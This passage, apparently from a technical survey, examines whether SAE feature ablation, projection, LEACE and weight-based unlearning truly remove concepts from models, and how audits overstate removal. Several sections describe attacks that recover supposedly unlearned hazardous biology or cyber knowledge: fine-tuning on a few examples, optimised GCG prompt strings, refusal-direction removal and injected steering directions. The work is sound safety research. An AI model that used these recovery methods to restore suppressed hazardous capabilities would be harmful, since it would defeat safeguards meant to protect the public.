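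Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in a language model, on Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task. A probe on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B identified the first letter of 95.8% of held-out words and word fragments. In five SAEs they examined closely, the main feature for a letter had an average F1 between 0.19 and 0.68, and combining it with up to four more features raised the best average only to 0.70. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, but at least this probe was tested on data it wasn't trained on. The combinations again required every feature to fire, so the gap could still reflect splitting.

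In one of their examples, the main feature for S in a TopK SAE with about 4,000 features failed to fire on 682 held-out tokens that start with S. On 486 of them, another feature carried the letter, so these are cases of absorption. The letter might be mainly in the SAE's reconstruction error only on the other 196. Even there, several features may have shared it, or the model may have encoded it too weakly for the probe to detect.

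They also trained SAEs without any images of tench. The best combination of TopK features still detected tench with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when the training data included tench. Features learned from other classes must have provided most of the information. The missing London boroughs are therefore weaker evidence about the error than they first appear, because a model could represent a borough by combining features for places, local government and London.

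One could distinguish these possibilities by training the same classifier on $h$, on the reconstruction $\hat h$ and on $e$, then testing all three on new examples. If the classifier did as well on $\hat h$ as on $h$, the gap would come from how the features were combined. If it also did well on $e$, ablating features would be unlikely to make the concept unreadable.

### How later layers rebuild a concept

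Everything so far concerns the layer where the ablation takes place. Each later layer reads the edited activations and adds its own output, which may include the concept. Let $D$ be what the ablated features would have contributed to a probe's score at a later layer, and let $U$ be what everything else contributes. The score is $D + U$ without the ablation and $U'$ with it. If $U' = U$, the rest of the model carries on as before and the concept survives only through existing redundancy. If $U' > U$, the rest of the model compensates, which is called self-repair. The share of the loss that it repairs is

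$$\frac{U' - U}{D} .$$

With $D = 6$ and $U = 4$, the score falls from 10 to 4 if nothing compensates. If $U'$ is 7, self-repair has recovered half the loss.

Some self-repair occurs because most language models rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. Suppose the vector has length 10 and ablation removes a part of length 6 that is perpendicular to the rest. The remainder has length $\sqrt{100 - 36} = 8$, so rescaling multiplies it by $10/8 = 1.25$. The other features and the error then contribute 25% more to the concept's score, although no part of the model has responded to the concept.

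Later layers can also compute the concept again. After a researcher ablates the "starts with S" feature on the word "short", the activation still identifies the word, and a later layer that encodes its spelling could compute the first letter again. Self-repair is best documented in attention heads, the parts of a model that copy information between tokens. When researchers ablate one head, later heads that previously contributed little sometimes compensate for part of the lost effect. This makes self-repair after feature ablation plausible, but removing a whole head is a different intervention, and the amount of repair may differ.

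A concept can also survive at other token positions. If a passage mentions a virus in its first sentence and the selected features fire only there, earlier layers may already have copied the information to later words, where the ablation has no effect. This is why Chanin and colleagues' ablations at the original word lost their effect in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B. This copying happens whether or not anyone ablates a feature, so it is not self-repair.

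In both cases, later layers compute everything from the edited layer's activations at all positions. If a probe can't detect the concept at the edited layer but can several layers later, the information must have been at another position or in a form the probe couldn't decode. Such an ablation would look successful if it were tested only with a probe trained at the edited layer and position.

Self-repair also makes weak results difficult to interpret. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) examined features related to translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, scoring the output against a reference translation. Twenty-two features turned up in all four search settings. In each model, only one of these consistently improved translation when amplified and harmed it when ablated. For several of the others, ablation changed the score by less than one point. They may have no role in translation, or the rest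 of the model may have compensated for their loss. A researcher can't tell which from the ablation score alone and would need to measure $U$ and $U'$ in the later layers.

### The French feature in Gemma 3

A capability can also survive because the ablated feature was responsible for only part of it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) tested whether Gemma 3 could still produce, understand and translate a language after a feature specific to that language was suppressed. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French but left intact its comprehension of French and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that interventions on SAE features change what a model tends to say but leave its knowledge in place.

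One possible explanation is that the model has a single representation of French, which the suppression weakened. Suppose its strength falls from 10 to 4, with the remaining 4 in other features or the error. If writing French requires a strength of 6 and understanding it only 2, the model stops writing French but still understands it. Under the three-part split, this would count as survival of one concept. The other possible explanation is that the model uses one mechanism to choose its output language and others to understand what it reads. The feature could belong to the first mechanism, and suppressing it might have removed that mechanism completely.

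Evidence from attention heads favours the second explanation. *Translation Heads* (2026) describes English-to-French translation by Gemma-3-12B with 1% of its heads ablated. When the ablated heads were those most involved in identifying the target language, the output mixed French with English and other languages. When they were those most involved in preserving meaning, the model kept writing French but left out some of the content. Each ablation damaged an ability that the other largely spared. One representation with two thresholds can't easily explain this, because the ability with the higher threshold should always fail first. However, the experiment separates the choice of language from the transfer of meaning, which is similar but not identical to separating production from comprehension.

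*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) argues the opposite, that language models read and write with a single entangled code. One of its experiments ablated a single attention head or a larger part of a layer at a time and compared the damage to comprehension with the damage to production. The study withdrew both of its summary statistics because one depended on the scales of the two scores and the other reflected a term the scores shared. The French result may have a related problem, since "intact" comprehension and "suppressed" production come from different tests, and the comprehension test may be easier.

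Suppressing the French feature more strongly, or ablating more French features, would help show whether the model understands and writes French using one representation or two separate mechanisms. If there is one representation, comprehension should eventually fail too, and before the model's other abilities do. If there are two mechanisms, the model could still understand French even after it completely loses the ability to write it. Two mechanisms seem more likely for now, at least for the choice of output language. If so, ablating the feature works for a developer who only wants the model to stop writing French, but not for one who wants it to lose the language. Two mechanisms would explain that failure even if the feature has no near-duplicates.

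### Why survival does not imply splitting

When a concept survives ablation, feature splitting is one explanation to test against others. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that models could regain suppressed behaviour while the clamped features stayed clamped. In the case they analysed, the recovery came mainly through the reconstruction error rather than other features. Even a search of the whole dictionary for near-duplicates could miss the cause in such a case.

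A simple check is to zero every feature in the dictionary and train a probe on what remains, $b + e$. The model would hardly function in this state, so only the probe's result is informative. If a concept that is readable after a targeted ablation is unreadable in $b + e$, the remaining features must have supplied something the probe needed, and it makes sense to look among them for near-duplicates and sub-concept features. If the concept is equally readable in $b + e$, the error is enough to explain its survival. Near-duplicates may remain in that case too, but ablating them probably wouldn't remove the concept.

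The check doesn't show whether the later layers use what the probe finds. A researcher could test that after the targeted ablation by removing only the error's contribution along $w$ and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. If the behaviour persists and no remaining feature contributes along $w$ either, the model may be rebuilding the concept from other positions, or the behaviour may never have depended on the direction the probe found.

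## How an audit of features can overstate removal

After ablating a set of features, a researcher will want to confirm that the concept has gone. The easiest check is whether those features are still active. Such a feature-level audit takes a set $T$ of named features and a dataset $D$, and compares each feature's activation on each token before the edit, $z_j(x)$, with its activation afterwards, $z'_j(x)$:

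$$R_T(D) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{j\in T} z'_j(x)}{\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{j\in T} z_j(x)} .$$

A score of 1, or 100% removal, means that no feature in $T$ fires anywhere in $D$ after the edit. To conclude that the concept is gone, the researcher has to assume that $T$ includes every feature that writes the concept, that $D$ includes every context in which the concept occurs, and that none of the concept is in the reconstruction error.

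The score also depends on how she obtains $z'_j$. If she reads it from the feature activations that the ablation just set to zero, the score is 1 by construction. She could instead pass the model's edited activation through the encoder again. If $r_j$ is the encoder direction of the only ablated feature, a ReLU SAE then gives $z'_j = z_j(1 - r_j \cdot d_j)$, or zero if that is negative. With $r_j \cdot d_j = 0.8$, a feature that fired at 10 still fires at 2. This version of the audit can therefore fail, but it mostly tests how well the feature's encoder and decoder directions match.

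### The running example after ablating A, B and G

The researcher ranked the features by activation and so ablated A, B and the unrelated G. The table shows four ways to measure the result, ignoring the reconstruction error. The concept signal is the combined activation of A, B and C, which write almost the same direction.

| Measurement | Tokens | Before | After | Apparent removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
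| Total activation of A, B and G | All 1,000 | 11,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Average concept signal | All 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Average concept signal | The 900 where A or B fires | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Average concept signal | The 100 where C fires | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The first row comes from auditing the same features that the researcher edited, so it confirms only that the ablation ran. It would be 100% whichever features she had ablated, even though ablating G alone would leave the concept untouched on every token.

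The 90% in the second row is correct as an average, but the concept is still at full strength on a tenth of its tokens, and it works there exactly as before. Weakening the concept to a tenth of its strength on every token would give the same average, but might leave it too faint for the later layers to use. The average also depends on the mix of contexts in the data. If C's contexts made up half of the concept's occurrences in deployment, the same ablation would remove only 50% of the signal.

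Even an audit that covers the whole dictionary can miss C if it reuses the selection data. If the forget set lacks C's contexts, C fires neither during selection nor during the audit. A new random sample from the same corpus doesn't help if the corpus also lacks those contexts, and a small sample can miss them even if the corpus contains them. If a context makes up a share $p$ of the corpus's tokens, the chance that $n$ independently drawn tokens all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. This is 12% for 20 tokens and a share of 10%, and 37% for 100 tokens and a share of 1%. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the number of passages is usually a better value for $n$.

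The remaining error is to assume that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive. A and B are inactive on C's 100 tokens after the ablation, but they were also inactive there before it. Similarly, the "starts with S" feature was inactive on "short" even though the model could spell the word.

### Features that match a concept and never fire

An audited feature can fail to fire on any instance of its concept, even if its decoder direction matches the concept almost exactly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in a small synthetic model that represented 22 known concepts well in eight dimensions. Bal trained 128-feature SAEs on this model and matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each concept alone in 500 inputs, checked whether the matched feature fired, and tested the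 effects of ablating it and of forcing it on.

In the better SAE, all 22 concepts had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.90, but two of those features (9%) never fired for their concept. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 concepts had such a match, and three of those features (17%) never fired. These are the relevant rates for features that look like good matches. The abstract's figure of up to 77% comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matches never fired, but only about a tenth of that SAE's matches reached the threshold.

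The two silent matches in the better SAE had absolute cosines above 0.999. In both, the model represented two concepts as opposite directions along one line, and the closest feature fired for one concept and never for the other. Ablating the feature had no effect on the second concept, but forcing it to a negative value produced that concept strongly. The result depends partly on ignoring the sign, since a signed comparison would have given a cosine near −1. Bal also looked only at the closest feature, and so could have missed a slightly less exact match with the correct sign.

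An audit of such a feature would find zero activation both before and after the edit. The score is 0/0, and a program that only checks whether the feature is active would count this as successful removal. Checking first that every audited feature fires on the concept in the unedited model avoids this mistake and takes one run of the encoder.

Bal repeated the exercise on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 handwritten concepts. Only seven concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5. One of those seven features never fired, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate. Another problem is that one feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so its failure to fire would be weak evidence about any of them.

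### Testing the output

An output test doesn't require choosing which features to check. If the model still answers questions about the concept correctly, the concept survived, whichever features carry it. In the running example, questions set in C's contexts would reveal the failure that the audit of A, B and G missed. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the concept may only be suppressed and the model may do better when asked differently. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) examines twelve unlearning methods and concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success and does not capture what the model writes in free text.

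*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the answer format. The researchers tested a model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology, placing an optimised string of tokens, found by a method called Enhanced GCG, before each question. Accuracy was 53.9% when they scored the model by which of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability, but 26.3% when they let it write an answer and checked the text. Someone who used only the letter scores would conclude that most of the knowledge had survived, while someone who used only the written answers would probably conclude the opposite.

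The answer format can also change which unlearning method looks better. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for the shortest added text that made a model give the right answer, and counted a success if that text was short enough. On free-text answers, RMU lowered the success rate for biology and cybersecurity. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the forget set's answers, tended to raise it above the original model's. When the model chose among four letters instead, both methods lowered the rate a little. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend testing every unlearned model in several formats and publishing all the results.

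### Reading the activations

A probe can detect a concept that the output doesn't reveal, and it isn't limited to named features. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding a concept's features in image models, uses a probe to decide how strongly to suppress them. It tries multipliers between 0 and −50 and chooses the weakest one after which a probe on the raw activations detects the concept in at most 5% of a set of examples. In the running example, an ablation that missed C would fail this rule, because C leaves the concept on 10% of its tokens, but it would pass if the surviving feature covered only 50 tokens.

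If a researcher uses a probe to set the strength of an ablation, that probe can't also serve as independent evidence of removal. A negative multiplier can push the probe's score below the threshold while leaving the concept readable in another way, so she needs a different probe for the final test. *ESSI* also measures removal on generated images, because its probe covers only one block of the model and later blocks can restore the concept.

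Probes of different strength test different things, as in the vowel experiment of *AudioSAE*. Compared with a restricted probe, a probe with unrestricted weights gives stronger evidence of deletion when it fails, but when it succeeds, it gives weaker evidence that the model can use what is left.

Activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another, tests use more directly. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take the original model, which knows the answer to a question about the forget set, and replace its activations at one layer with those of a model trained only on the retain set. The log-probability of the correct answer falls by some amount $\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}$. They repeat this with activations from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}$, and calculate

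$$\text{erasure at the layer} = \frac{\Delta_{\mathrm{unl}}}{\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}}, \text{ limited to the range from 0 to 1.}$$

If the two drops are 0.5 and 2, erasure is 25%. The overall score averages erasure over the layers where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_{\mathrm{ret}}$.

A low score shows that the original model can still get the answer from the unlearned model's activations, but the unlearned model itself may not be able to if its later layers have changed. Feature ablation avoids this problem because it leaves the later layers unchanged. Computing the score also requires a model trained without the forget set, which is rarely available for a broad concept such as a virus.

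### Residual knowledge as shared information

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what survives in bits. Let $Y$ be 1 if an input belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, $B$ the original model's activation on that input, and $U$ the unlearned model's. The information that the original activation carries about $Y$ splits into two parts:

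$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\mathrm{uniq}} + I_{\cap} .$$

The first part, which Goel and colleagues call unlearned knowledge, is available only from the original model. The second, $I_\cap$, is available from either model, and they define it as residual knowledge.

The estimate of residual knowledge uses two linear probes, one trained on $B$ and the other on $U$, to predict $Y$. The probes must give the same prediction for each input. Residual knowledge is the entropy of $Y$ minus the probes' average prediction loss. If forget and other inputs are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. When both models reveal $Y$ perfectly, both probes can predict it correctly every time, so the loss is zero and residual knowledge is 1 bit. When $U$ reveals nothing about $Y$, the best prediction the probes can share is 50% on every input. The loss is then 1 bit and residual knowledge is zero, however well $Y$ can be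 predicted from $B$.

Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Their results for Llama 8B include forget quality, which measures how closely the model's outputs resemble those of a model retrained without the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum of the last two |
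|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

The output measure can miss large differences in residual knowledge. On Gemma 9B, NPO and its variant SimNPO both had a forget quality of 0.73, but residual knowledge was 0.23 bits for one and 0.13 bits for the other.

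They also compared residual knowledge with the success of two attacks, one that fine-tunes the model on a few harmless examples and one that removes a refusal direction from its activations. The reported correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the refusal direction, all higher than those for a standard test of whether a model has seen a text. The paper also describes these figures as regression coefficients. If they are ordinary correlations, residual knowledge accounts for at most about half of the variation in attack success.

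The last column of the table casts doubt on the precision of the estimates. By the definition above, unlearned and residual knowledge add up to $I(Y;B)$, which depends only on the original model and the labels. The sum should therefore be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and it varies about as much for the other two models. The ranking of methods may well be right, since it is similar across models, but small differences in bits don't mean much.

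It is also unclear how far the measure captures knowledge. A model that reliably declines questions about forgotten authors has to recognise those questions, but it need not retain the answers. Two probes that both predict $Y$ correctly also agree, even if one relies on the original knowledge and the other on a trace left by the unlearning. The retrained model's score of 0.002 rules out a simple difference in topic between the two sets of questions, because that would be detectable in the retrained model too. The score can't rule out traces of the unlearning, because the retrained model never went through it.

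Because the probes don't depend on a choice of features, this method would count what C contributes in the running example. But it averages over tokens, as the feature-level audit does. Suppose the data contain 1,000 tokens with the concept and 1,000 without it, and that after the ablation only C's 100 tokens reveal the concept. Residual knowledge can then be at most

$$1 - \tfrac{1900}{2000}\, H\!\left(\tfrac{900}{1900}\right) \approx 0.05 \text{ bits},$$

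where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. A concept that is fully intact on a tenth of its tokens would thus score lower than the best unlearning method in the table. Goel and colleagues also define a risk score for single inputs, which is high when both probes give a high probability of membership and agree closely. An audit could use it to find the contexts that the average conceals.

Goel and colleagues base their estimates on linear probes at the final layer, which can miss information stored in a nonlinear form or at another layer. They describe the result as a lower bound, so a high value is more informative than a low one.

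### Tests that put the concept back

Besides missing a concept that survived ablation, an audit can wrongly report that a removed concept survived. A strong probe may detect a signal that the rest of the model doesn't use, and a test meant to recover the concept may itself introduce it.

Fine-tuning attacks show how hard it can be to judge whether knowledge survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues discuss an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which training on just five retain examples raised a model's accuracy on supposedly forgotten biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Five examples can hardly teach that much biology, so the natural explanation is that the knowledge survived. Results from training on more examples are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions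 about TOFU's invented authors, and it then did significantly better on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess the answers. In an unlearned model, the same improvement would look like recovered knowledge.

Prompts can supply information too. Feng and colleagues estimate that specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes

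$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits},$$

while a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. An attack string could therefore have room for all the answers it appears to recover. This is a limit on capacity, and a string optimised on fewer than ten questions has no obvious way to learn the answers to the rest.

As further evidence, they trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to optimise a string on this model. Putting the string in front of the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers over from the memorising model, or it may just have helped the original model use biology it had already learned or choose better among the answer letters. Optimising a string on the original model would help to separate these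 explanations.

A test that uses SAE features can explicitly supply information to the model. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested image models whose weights developers had edited to erase a concept. For cats, they compared the original model's activations on prompts such as a cat in a street with its activations on the same prompts with a dog instead. They selected 30 SAE features that responded less to the cat after the erasure, combined the original model's values for these features into a fixed direction, and added that direction to the erased model while it generated an image.

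Shi and colleagues ran this test on 67 combinations of a concept and an erasure method, using two rules to choose locations in the model. With the more successful rule, a classifier detected the erased concept in 40% of the test images on average. The rate was 2% with a direction of equal size made from random features, and 4% with one made for a different concept. These comparisons show that the right direction matters, but not that the erased model still contained the concept. The direction comes from a model that has learned the concept, and Shi and colleagues found that it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They therefore claim only that the erased model responds to the direction, and leave open how much of the concept it retained.

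The classifier may also have overcounted cats, since some images had cat fur but no cat. In the main experiment, cats returned in 76% of test images after erasure by a method called UCE, but some development choices were based on results from the test scenes. On newly generated scenes, with the direction fixed in advance, the classifier found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random direction. That difference was below the margin required for a recovery in the main experiment. The new scenes may have been harder, but tuning on the test data would also be expected to cause a drop of this size.

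A failed recovery is just as hard to interpret. After an attempt to erase Van Gogh's style with one method, the feature direction recovered nothing at the locations chosen by one of the rules. Concept Inversion, an attack that learns an artificial word from 25 reference images, recovered the style in every test image. Neither result shows whether the style survived erasure. Concept Inversion could have learned it from the reference images.

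### Controls for both errors

A model that never learned the concept is the most useful control for information supplied by the recovery test. If the test also finds the concept in that model, it must have supplied the concept or rewarded guessing. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 30% to 60% in a model that has undergone unlearning, and from 30% to 50% in a model that never learned the concept. Only the 10-percentage-point difference between the two gains is evidence that the concept survived.

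This control is harder to interpret when the test adds a direction to the activations. A model trained from scratch without cats would probably use different internal directions, so it might not respond to the added one for that reason alone. Fine-tuning a model on an invented concept largely avoids this problem, because the original model never learned the concept and most of its directions should be nearly the same as the fine-tuned model's.

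Researchers can also test an audit method on models with and without the knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, and calculates the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this test to models that handle images as well as text. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, the probability was 0.72 for ROUGE, which compares the wording of a model's answer with that of the correct answer, and 0.97 for their patching score. However, the patching score used a retrained model for comparison and ROUGE did not, and all 60 models were versions of the same small Llama model. Researchers could test a feature-level audit the same way, but only for concepts for which both kinds of model exist.

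Other controls address more specific errors.

| Control | Error that it can reveal | Result that supports the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model before the edit | The test is too weak to find the concept, or the audited feature never fires for it | The test finds the concept |
| A model that never learned the concept | The test supplies what it finds | Much less recovery than in the edited model |
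| Random features or directions of equal size | Any disturbance has the same effect | Little or no recovery |
| Training labels in random order | The probe fits noise | Accuracy at chance on new data |
| Contexts absent from selection and tuning | The result holds only for familiar text | Similar results in each context |
| Removal of the signal that the probe detected | The model doesn't use that signal | The model's behaviour changes |

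The last control needs care, because self-repair can keep the model's behaviour the same even if the model uses the signal. An unused signal may be harmless for someone who only wants to stop a behaviour, but it still matters if other people can train their own classifiers on the activations or fine-tune the model to use the signal again.

### What an audit report has to state

To check a claim that a concept was removed, a reader needs to know which features the researcher edited, at which layer and with what clamp value. The reader also needs to know which features the researcher audited, how the researcher chose them, and how often each one fired on the concept before the edit. If the audited features are the same as the edited ones, the score shows only that the edit was applied.

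The report also has to identify the data used to select features, tune the clamp and run the audit, and state any overlap between them. It should give the average result and the result for each context, with the number of independent passages. If an audit finds no survivors in $n$ independent passages, the 95% upper confidence bound on the survival rate is about $3/n$, or about 3% for 100 passages.

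To interpret a probe's result, the reader needs to know the layer, the token positions, the type of classifier, how strongly it was regularised and whether it was trained before or after the edit. For a recovery test, Feng and colleagues propose stating an injection budget, a limit on the information the test may supply. Researchers could start by reporting the number of training examples, the length of an optimised prompt or the source of an added direction, along with the result of the same test on a model that never learned the concept.

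The conclusion should claim no more than the tests support. In the running example, the researcher could state that she set A, B and G to zero and then ran a probe, trained on the unedited activations, on 1,000 new concept tokens. The probe detected the concept on all 1,000 tokens before the ablation and on 100 afterwards, and those 100 were all in contexts where C fires.

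## Whether edits outside the feature basis have the same problem

Developers can also remove a concept without zeroing individual SAE features, by projecting a direction out of the activations or fine-tuning the model's weights. Such an edit might leave near-duplicates behind. Separately, a feature-level audit might not describe the edited model correctly. The edit could remove the concept thoroughly and still appear to fail an audit that depends on an SAE dictionary. It could equally appear to pass while leaving some of the concept in place.

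### Projecting out a direction

Projecting out feature A's decoder direction removes everything the activation has along that line:

$$h' = h - (d_A\cdot h)\,d_A .$$

Ablation subtracts $z_A d_A$, so it changes nothing on tokens where A is inactive. Projection depends on $h$ itself and acts on every token. Suppose only B fires on a token, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between $d_A$ and $d_B$, which both have length 1. B's contribution $z_B d_B$ then becomes

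$$z_B\,(d_B - \rho\, d_A), \qquad \text{with length } z_B\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Most of this remainder distinguishes B from A. Only a fraction $1-\rho$ of B's contribution is left along the average of the two decoder directions.

| Cosine between A and B | Length of B's contribution left | Part along their average left | Left after ablating A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 31% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.74 | 67% | 26% | 100% |
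| 0.50 | 87% | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Projection therefore affects close duplicates that ablation misses. The result is less clear at a cosine of 0.74, the value for the determiner pair in Pythia-160M. A newly trained probe could probably find the two-thirds of the length that remains, but the later layers may respond mainly to the part that has shrunk to a quarter of its original size.

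Sub-concept features are harder to remove by projecting out a decoder direction. In the algebra and geometry example, the two decoder directions are perpendicular when $\sigma = 1$, so projecting out the algebra direction leaves geometry's whole contribution, including the shared vector $m$. Projecting out $m$ would remove it from both sub-concepts and from the reconstruction error. Projecting out a concept's own direction would also deal with absorption. Removing the direction $p$ for "starts with S" from an activation of $p + c$ leaves $c$, which ablating any selection of features could not achieve. But $m$ and $p$ are not decoder directions of the algebra and "short" features, so a researcher has to estimate them from labelled examples.

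The disadvantage is that projection also changes tokens that have nothing to do with the concept. If a concept worth keeping has a cosine of 0.95 with the removed direction, it too loses all but 31% of its length. A different linear edit could spare it, but Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that this has a price. Any linear map that removes one direction and leaves another exactly as it was must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

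$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

This is 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. If the two directions lie on the same line, no linear map can do it.

### What linear erasure guarantees

LEACE computes a linear edit from activations labelled for the concept. As Samanta and colleagues summarise it, the edit is guaranteed to remove the linear information about the labels while distorting the activations as little as possible. The average activation is then the same with and without the concept, and no linear probe can predict the labels better than a guess that ignores the activation. Because LEACE works on the whole activation, this holds whether the information was in one feature, in several near-duplicates or in the reconstruction error.

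LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes for the erased concept, so a concept with several parts can remain detectable in other ways. Suppose half of the mathematics tokens have the activation $m + s$ (algebra), the other half have $m - s$ (geometry), and all other tokens have zero. Mathematics tokens average $m$ and the others average zero, so LEACE removes $m$. This leaves $s$ on algebra tokens, $-s$ on geometry tokens and zero elsewhere. A linear probe for mathematics now fails because both averages are zero. But a nonlinear probe can detect mathematics from the size of the activation along $s$, and a linear probe can still detect geometry alone.

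The result also depends on how common each part is. If algebra made up four-fifths of the mathematics in later data, the average for mathematics would be $0.8s - 0.2s = 0.6s$, and a linear probe trained on those data would work again. So a forget set with the wrong mix of contexts can be a problem for LEACE as well as for feature selection.

LEACE also doesn't guarantee that other concepts are preserved. Samanta and colleagues tested it on small autoencoders that compress 16 inputs into four numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. In 30 of these models, two inputs, A and B, had exactly opposite directions. Erasing B with LEACE reduced the AUROC for detecting B from 0.853 to 0.502, where 0.5 is chance, but it also more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. Projecting out B's direction had almost the same effect on both measures.

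### Training weights to avoid chosen directions

A developer can train the weights so that the activations have little length along the chosen directions, instead of projecting at every run. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* tried this with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens. At each of three layers, the researchers chose the 64 features with the highest mean squared activation on forget text relative to retain text. They then penalised the squared length of the activations within the span of those features' decoder directions. Other loss terms protected the model's performance on ordinary text and its answers to general multiple-choice questions.

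This penalty applies to the activation itself, whichever feature fires, so it should reach close duplicates of the selected features. If two near-duplicates are both among the 64, the space also contains the small difference between them. To test whether the selection mattered, the researchers repeated the training with random decoder directions and with random directions in the whole activation space. They measured accuracy on MMLU and on WMDP-Cyber, a set of four-option questions about hazardous cybersecurity.

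| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| 64 selected decoder directions | 26.8% | 60.3% |
| 64 random decoder directions | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| 64 random Gaussian directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |

The selected directions brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, but random decoder directions produced about four-fifths of that drop, and random Gaussian directions produced two-thirds. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 64 random Gaussian directions contain, on average, only 1.6% of any vector's squared length, so they can hardly have contained most of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity. Much of the drop therefore probably came from general damage to the model.

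The written answers support the same conclusion. On 100 of the cybersecurity questions, the model returned an empty response 91% of the time with the selected directions and 90% with the Gaussian ones. The median total probability it gave the four answer letters fell from 98% to 0.2%, so the accuracy score was based on comparing four answers the model would almost never give. On 24 questions, the model still ranked the correct letter highest but wrote nothing.

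Weaker suppression damaged the model less, but the selected directions then had little advantage over the Gaussian ones. At settings where both gave 62.7% accuracy on MMLU, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber was 34.2% for the selected directions and 35.4% for the Gaussian ones. The 95% interval for the difference includes zero, and the researchers picked this pair of settings after seeing the results.

In a later experiment with a new SAE at a single layer, training reduced the squared length in the selected space by 86%, from 473 to 65, on texts kept for development. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell only from 43.0% to 38.2%, about a quarter of the distance to chance, and some of that drop may reflect damage to the model, since 7 of 25 responses were empty. The knowledge may have survived in other directions or layers, although an audit limited to the selected directions would have suggested that most of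 it was gone. This was one training run, chosen from twelve combinations of settings.

### Using features to guide a weight edit

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) penalises the features' activations instead of the space their decoders span. It selects features that fire more often, and have a much higher total activation, on the forget text than on the retain text. It then fine-tunes the weights to lower these features' activations on the forget text while keeping the model's activations on the retain text close to their original values. Unlike an ablation, the change is in the weights, so someone who downloads the model can't simply switch it off.

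On Llama-3.1-8B, the feature-guided weight edit lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, but accuracy on ordinary biology only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU, which doesn't use features, lowered the two scores to 34.5% and 67.8%. On Gemma-2-2B, RMU removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge but again did more harm to ordinary biology. Features therefore seem to help a weight edit spare related knowledge, although the fluency of Llama's writing about biology also fell, from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale of 0 to 2.

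These scores don't show what happened to near-duplicates, and the loss gives only weak reasons to expect their removal. If the method selects A and B but not their near-duplicate C, the penalties on A and B are zero wherever only C fires. Another term penalises the average activation of all features on forget text, but it affects C no more than any unrelated feature. C might still weaken, because the weights that produce A's direction in one context may also produce C's in another. Ablation can't weaken C this way, since it doesn't change the weights.

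Silencing a feature also takes less than removing what it writes. Suppose feature A has encoder direction $r$ and decoder direction $d$, scaled so that $r \cdot d = 1$, and that it fires at $z$. If we ignore its threshold, the smallest change to the activation that silences it is

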